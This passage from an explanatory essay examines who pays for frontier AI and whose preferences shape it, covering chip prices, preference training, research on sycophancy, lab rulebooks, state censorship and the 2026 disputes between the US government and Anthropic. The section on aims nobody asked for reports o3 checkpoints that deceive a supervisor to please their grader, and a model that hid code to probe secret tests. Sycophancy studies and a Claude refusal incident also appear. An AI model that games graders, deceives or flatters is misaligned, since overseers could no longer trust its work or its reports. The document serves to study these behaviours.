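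Consumers are paying part of the cost through higher device prices. Microsoft's Xbox console costs $600, a third more than a year ago, and Apple has raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) reports that smartphone prices have risen by about 15% on average, and by more in places where people can least afford it. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, sells for more than twice its launch price of $1,999. Some people have stopped buying. Smartphone shipments fell by about 20% in the third quarter, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã* (2026).

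A defender of the consumer view could reply that consumers are only outbidding themselves, because the people who want phones also want chatbots, and both need memory. That is partly true of a ChatGPT subscriber in California, but much less true of someone in a poor country who can no longer afford a basic phone and has never paid for an AI service. Memory goes first to the bidders with more money, as compute would in Zuckerberg's proposed auction.

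The high prices should eventually bring more supply. Manufacturers expect to increase DRAM capacity by 50% between 2026 and 2028, when new factories open. Phone and console buyers are helping to pay for those factories, many of them by paying more for the same device. Gamers once helped pay for better graphics chips in a similar way, but they got better games in return.

### Three ways to count the payers

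A payment can pass through several companies before it reaches a chipmaker, so the figures above don't show who ultimately pays. DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, is one of OpenAI's business customers. Somebody who orders dinner pays DoorDash, DoorDash pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company, and the cloud company pays Nvidia. OpenAI records DoorDash's payment as business revenue, although some of the money came from people ordering meals.

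Economists call this derived demand, meaning that a business wants one thing because its customers want another. It is a good reason not to conclude from OpenAI's accounts that consumers have become unimportant, but it doesn't show that consumers direct frontier computing. Households also pay indirectly for most of the world's steel and container ships, and nobody infers that they direct the steel industry. Someone ordering noodles on DoorDash chooses the restaurant but not the AI model, which DoorDash can replace with a cheaper one without telling anyone.

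Advertising makes the chain of payment longer still. Someone spends an hour on Instagram, a shoe company pays Meta to reach them, and Meta spends the money on chips. The shoe company recovers the cost from its customers, including some who never use Instagram. The Instagram user provides attention, which Meta uses more chips to capture. That user can reduce Meta's income a little by leaving, but has no way to ask Meta to use fewer chips for the feed and more for medical research.

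Investors complicate the count in a different way, because they pay for machines before anybody has used them. The answer therefore depends on whether one counts the person who hands over the money, the person who finally uses the result, or the person who loses if the machines turn out to be worthless:

| Spending | Immediate payer | Final user | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales by usage | Mostly businesses | Their staff and customers | Anthropic's investors |
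| Free version of ChatGPT | OpenAI's investors and paying customers, with some help from advertisers | Mostly individuals | OpenAI's investors |
| Meta's feeds and advertisements | Advertisers | People scrolling, and advertisers | Meta's shareholders |
| Data centres under construction | Hyperscalers and lenders | Nobody yet | Shareholders, lenders, and chipmakers that guarantee debt |

The immediate payers are mostly businesses, which buy AI or advertising. Consumers make up a much larger share of final users than of payers, since ChatGPT's free users alone outnumber the staff of every company that buys from Anthropic. States rank behind businesses and consumers as both payers and users, although they pay for some public systems and buy some services from the labs.

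Investors and a few large companies bear most of the risk, but ordinary households bear some through their savings. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz expect Anthropic to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 soon, and funds that track those indexes would then buy its shares automatically. A teacher whose pension is in one of these funds would help finance Anthropic's data centres without having chosen to, and would lose money if the data centres stood empty.

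The most useful measure depends on the question. Final use best measures who benefits from today's systems, and immediate payment shows whose complaints a company is most likely to answer. Risk is more informative about the size and timing of the next generation of machines, because those who accept it have to commit before the machines have users. Their guesses rest partly on existing demand, and Anthropic could hardly have raised so much without its extraordinary growth in sales. Even so, if investors had stopped in the middle of 2026, Anthropic could have kept paying for the computing it was using with its customers' money, but it could not have promised $895 billion for more.

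## Whose preferences the systems learn

Whose preferences a model follows depends mostly on how the lab trained it and what instructions it receives in use. Paying for the machines it runs on is not enough to determine how it behaves. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, for example, the customer, the bank, the lab that trained the model and the lab's investors may all want different answers from it.

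### How preference training works

A model that has only learned from a mass of text can continue a document, but it is a poor assistant. Labs usually turn it into one in four steps:

1. People or existing models write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and a rater picks the better of two.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
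4. The first model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a program adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

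Here *e* is about 2.718. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices raters made.

The formula doesn't include why a rater chose an answer, so a correct answer and a charming one can earn the same score. It also combines all the raters' choices into a single set of scores. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.4 points ahead, and the fourth step then pushes the model towards A for everybody, including people who agree with the other 40%.

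The raters whose preferences train a system need not be its users. An early and influential example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the preferences, following guidelines written by OpenAI's researchers and working mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model was learning the preferences of these groups rather than those of humanity.

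Labs now combine several kinds of score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company also decides how much each score counts. Suppose it uses only two, quality and user approval, and gives approval a weight of *w*:

total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

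An honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 1 for approval. Their totals are:

honest answer = 1 − *w*

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + *w* = 0.6 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. At a weight of 25%, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.70. At 30%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns. The company chooses *w*, although users supply the approval in this example.

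### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI concluded that several changes, including the new score, had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

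Users' approval also helped the update pass its final review. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. Three days after the rollout, the company began to withdraw the update and later called the release the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that users' preferences can shape a model in ways that neither they nor the company wanted. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged flattery. But OpenAI chose to collect the ratings, and it decided how much they should count and when to stop. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also admitted that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

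Users had more success when they protested. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some people had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth or thought of it as a companion. Their complaints led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, those users could have kept using it.

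The protesters may not simply have wanted flattery, since the version they lost was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. People also disagree about what counts as flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about flattery in about 9% of the user discussions it examined, often because ChatGPT had validated harmful thoughts or bad decisions. Other users valued the same behaviour as support.

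### What people choose and what they later endorse

Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it was in 11 leading models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

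Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that researchers had set either to affirm what the participant had done or to disapprove. People who talked to the affirming chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

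A company that trained on those ratings would get a more flattering model, and its customers would come back to it. But the experiments didn't include a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may exist because people dislike disapproval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. The flattered group felt better understood by their chatbot than the neutral group did. They spent as much time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those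 who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

That majority is well above the third that chance would produce, yet almost half of the participants wanted something else. A lab with a single default model would disappoint them, whereas Zuckerberg's plan for personal agents could in principle give each person the kind they prefer. It would also let people choose a flattering agent, which could affect their friendships.

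Competition may not make models more and more flattering without limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four personalities. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the share of final answers that were correct was:

| Personality | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
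| Strongly flattering | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to discuss political questions with one of the four. The objective personality got the worst ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the default. But neither flattering personality did significantly better than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. Users therefore seem to give higher ratings for agreeableness only up to a point. The experiment did not separate tone from disagreement, so the objective personality may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing.

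Raters also reward qualities that nobody asked for. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature of an answer most strongly linked to its rating, though the survey about participants' priorities had not mentioned it. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this does not prove that the raters judged badly, but a model trained on such ratings could learn to pad its answers.

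Users also rate answers too early, before they have acted on them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often changed their assessment of an answer after acting on it, especially of its accuracy and relevance. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who worked on technical problems with a flattering chatbot mostly failed to notice the flattery. One blamed the poor results on having asked uninformed questions. This weakens the claim that users will leave an agent that serves them badly, because people who blame themselves have no reason to switch.

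A similar pattern appears outside the laboratory, in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations that might weaken people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. These were a small share of the total, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper allows for a more benign explanation, that some people want to hand decisions over.

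The obvious remedy is to train models on what people endorse later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging by their later preferences, still supports what happened. For example, someone who sends an angry email at night satisfies a preference but may regret it the next morning.

But someone has to choose the later time, and a model can change its user's preferences in the meantime. A person flattered for months may sincerely endorse the flattery. Pueyo's objection to markets, that firms also shape what people want, applies equally to this remedy. It would be fairer to ask for people's verdict after they had seen how a candid assistant handled the same problem, though few users would make the effort.

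The fears about influence may also be too general. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was sycophantic on average, but talking to it made people's choices less polarised. Flattery seems most harmful when people ask a chatbot to judge their own conduct, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### How two labs rank themselves, businesses and users

Besides using ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

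OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It sets up a chain of command in which OpenAI writes the rules, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within whatever limits remain, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products on the model. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, which nobody below OpenAI can override. Users can change many lesser defaults by asking.

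Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should usually give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users. This order is looser than OpenAI's. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and may refuse unethical instructions even from Anthropic. It should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But when its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object if Anthropic decides to stop or retrain it, but should not resist.

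Both companies thus rank themselves above the businesses that supply much of their income, and those businesses above users. The bank in the chatbot example could tell either company's model to discuss only complaints, and the customer could not undo that. Under Anthropic's constitution, however, a business may restrict Claude but may not turn it against its users. Claude should tell people when it cannot help, so that they can look elsewhere, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

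This order has reasons other than self-interest. A model that obeyed users above all would help a fraudster as readily as his victim, and a school that used it as a maths tutor could not stop pupils from asking it for gambling advice. The company is also the one that courts and customers will blame. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, under which an agent shares its user's goals within legal and safety boundaries, ranks users higher, but Meta would still set those boundaries.

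OpenAI has also promised to restrain itself. Its post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of an effort to let more people understand and help shape AI. In it, OpenAI says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does users no good. Outsiders can hold the company to this promise only if they can detect a breach, and OpenAI does not publish the weights it gives to different scores.

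The new Spec also covers cases where what a user wants now may differ from what they would want on reflection. GPT, as the document now calls the model, may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but should not treat its own prediction of regret as a decision. If someone asks GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, GPT should remind them of the earlier request, and order the cake if they explicitly cancel it. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. Under either rule the user decides, but the rules differ on whether the user's earlier or later choice prevails, and OpenAI has picked one rule for everybody.

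These rankings describe what the companies want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. Powerful customers can also contest a ranking, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses.

### What governments want models to say

China regulates the content of AI systems most directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. Developers must compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also compile at least 500 questions on subjects it should be able to discuss, such as Chinese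 politics, culture and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement stops developers from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

The American government has used its purchasing power to influence how language models answer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

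The order does not cover private sales, and suppliers can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. It is therefore much weaker than the Chinese rules, under which a company that fails to comply can lose access to the whole domestic public. Its neutrality is odd, though, because the only dogma it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order could also affect private users indirectly if a lab finds it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government.

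Some evidence supports the complaint behind the order. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the answers of nearly all the models. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study does not show that the answers were wrong or that anyone slanted them on purpose.

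Models also differ by country of origin. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), asked a range of models to describe about 4,000 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models differed in how favourably they described people on opposite sides of geopolitical conflicts. Assessments also varied among Western models, and between Chinese and English responses from the same model. Training text could explain much of this without any government's involvement, because Chinese and American writers describe the same people differently.

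Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found clearer signs of state influence in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse. It was also larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and in English, so the language of the question cannot be the main cause.

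A Chinese user pays for a domestic chatbot, or sees its advertisements, but cannot get it to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre freely. The state's permission matters more to the company than the customer's money. The state has less control once a company publishes a model's weights, because others can then retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 requests concerning some 300 censored topics and released a version that answered them. Most people who download a model will never retrain it, so the model they use will still reflect the Chinese state's preferences.

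### Aims that nobody asked for

Companies, users and governments all affect a model through scores or tests, and a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of what the score was meant to measure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason through problems. The versions were saved at different stages of one long training run, in which an automatic grader scored the model's work. None had received safety training.

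A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to follow its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader and its developers. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

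Both copies then faced the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The difference between the copies shows how much the grader's supposed wishes mattered:

effect of the grader = promises broken when it rewards finishing − promises broken when it rewards honesty

This difference was 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. In one example, the late version first considered in its written reasoning whether the grader would pass an honest admission of failure. It concluded that the grader would not, decided to finish the task, and only then described the broken promise as explicit deception.

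The same thing happened with choices that have no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, the model's tendency to side with one or the other hardly changed during training. So the model had become more responsive to the authority that scored it, but not to authority in general.

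This was a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The public version of o3 also had safety training, which could have reduced the effect. But Højmark and colleagues point to related behaviour in a released model. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its draft submissions to extract information about secret tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

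More training may not remove the problem. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will also get full marks on a test of honesty, leaving the training program no error to correct. OpenAI built the grader for o3, but that did not make the model loyal to OpenAI. If a superintelligent agent had the same tendency, it might follow its user, its maker or a government only while it expected one of them to check the result.

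## Whether governments can direct the companies

Governments can try to control an AI company's systems in two ways. They can use the power to permit to stop a system, by forbidding its sale, cutting off its chips or taking it away from its users. If they have a share of the power to specify, they can also steer it by deciding what it is for. Superintelligence would serve a state that could steer it, while a state that could only stop it would have just a veto. The US government tried both in 2026 and was much better at stopping systems than at steering them.

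### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to prevent a forbidden use.

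That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

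Lin noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The first threat, the only one Hegseth carried out, would stop the military from using Claude. The second would have steered Claude towards uses Anthropic had ruled out.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have closed Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also rent Anthropic its computers. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*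 that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left most customers unaffected.

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. Compared with Anthropic's revenue in 2025, it was worth at most:

$100 million a year ÷ $4.59 billion ≈ 2%

The harm to Anthropic's other business could have been much greater. The company presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still kept both limits, and investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the public offering that November.

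OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The company says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the directing of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic over. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". The real disagreement may have been over who decides doubtful cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that officers would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception.

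### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but conceded during the case that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. Michael's own conduct also counted against the designation. On 4 March, two days after he described Anthropic in a memorandum as a hostile party, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and she permanently blocked the broader measures. She added that the Pentagon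 was free to buy AI from someone else.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. It was enough that Claude's training might make it refuse a task during an operation, and Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given little weight to such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency used the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malicious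 intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the government's case well: decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and a supplier that can withhold or alter a vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a weaker one for treating Claude as uniquely dangerous. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but so is any language model the Pentagon might use instead.

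Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

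Neither side has given way, so the Pentagon has lost a model it wanted and Anthropic has lost a customer. The appeals court's ruling may matter more for other suppliers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests the government could now use the 2018 law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A smaller company that depended on defence work might drop its restrictions before the government threatened it.

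### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department had a stronger tool than the Pentagon. Export controls restrict sending goods and technology abroad, but also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner receives controlled technology inside the United States. The 12 June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore also applied inside the country, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

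Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not sort its users by nationality that evening, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software, which can pass on requests without identifying who made them. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and shutting the models down for everyone was the only sure way to obey it at once.

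Amazon and other companies helped prompt the order, which was one of the strongest uses of state power over AI so far. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government acted after they warned that people could get around the models' safeguards for malicious purposes. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that holding every lab to this standard would essentially stop new releases. As Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, Amazon had reasons both to protect it and to weaken it, and its warning was not necessarily a request for a ban.

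Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and to their foreign employees. The government withdrew the order four days later, 18 days after issuing it. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The company had at least promised to work with the government on standards and future releases.

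OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, to approved partners at the government's request. The request had no legal force of its own, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a lab that displeased the Commerce Department.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February but obeyed the export control order in June. A supplier can legally decline a contract, but breaking an export control is a crime. Anthropic also agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, though it complained that this order did not follow one. Customers abroad had even less say than the company. Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries have expressed frustration at depending on decisions made in Washington.

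### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general, so the accord's title doesn't refer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

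The two-page accord has four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team tests whether that monitoring works and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

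No law backs the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, leaving the companies to work out standards together. The auditors report to each company's board, so the first people to learn of a failure will usually have an interest in keeping it quiet. Zuckerberg controls Meta's board, so the fourth layer there is only as independent as he allows.

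The accord could still have some effect. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it harder to explain why it has none, and the text allows the measures to be made law later. But the accord is poor evidence of how much the state can demand, because Trump, who opposes new AI rules and wants the companies to stay ahead of China, demanded so little. The government gave up nothing, and the companies agreed to the kinds of checks that some of them already carried out.

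### Chips and remote access

The US government also uses export rules against labs it cannot give orders to. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres in other countries, because the chips never entered China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

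Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, seems vulnerable. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the rule is too new for anyone to have seen its effect.

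Because an open model's lag grows daily until its successor comes out, a rough calculation shows what such a delay would mean:

average lag = lag at launch + half the time between releases

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. With a release every six months, the average lag would be 64 + 91 = 155 days, or about five months. With one release a year, it would be 64 + 182 = 246 days, or about eight months. Other open-weight labs might shorten the lag by releasing models in between, though the Chinese labs face the same rule. But a lab with fewer chips would probably also start further behind at each launch.

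This would affect users of open models everywhere, including Americans, because slower competitors put less pressure on the leading companies to lower prices. But the rule gives the US government no say in what Moonshot builds with the chips it has, or in whether it publishes the weights. The rule will also work only until Chinese manufacturers can supply enough chips.

### What the government could stop and what it could steer

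Setting these cases side by side shows where the government succeeded:

| Case | What the government wanted | Legal instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Claude for all lawful uses | Two procurement laws, and a threat to use the Defense Production Act | Anthropic kept its limits and lost Pentagon work |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreigners | Export control | Anthropic complied at once, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days |
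| GPT-5.6 | A limited first release | None | OpenAI agreed |
| White House accord | Internal and outside checks | None | Six companies promised them |
| Remote access to chips | Less computing for Chinese companies | Export licences | In force since November |

The government got its way quickly when it wanted a company to do less, such as serve fewer people or release a model more slowly. It failed in the one case where it wanted a model available for purposes its maker had ruled out.

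This difference probably has causes that will outlast the Trump administration. Officials can easily check whether a company has switched a model off, but they will find it much harder to tell whether engineers who dislike a project are doing their best work on it. Stopping a model also takes one decision, whereas steering it takes continued work by people who understand it. American law also lets a company challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did.

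The two powers aren't completely separate, because a government can influence how a model behaves by threatening to stop it. If a lab expects officials to block any release with weak safeguards, it will build stronger ones. But this threat works better for adding restrictions than for removing them. An official can plausibly ban a model for being dangerous, but would struggle to justify denying it to the whole public for refusing to help with surveillance. Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor came close to a threat of the second kind, and Lin blocked it.

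The Defense Production Act remains the main untested power. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, so an order to supply the same model without them would have required no new engineering. If Claude's training had made it refuse the work, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to retrain it. No court has had to decide whether the Act could compel a company to do that. Until one does, the events of 2026 are good evidence that the American government can stop a frontier model, but only weak evidence that it could never direct one.

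### What the government needs from the companies

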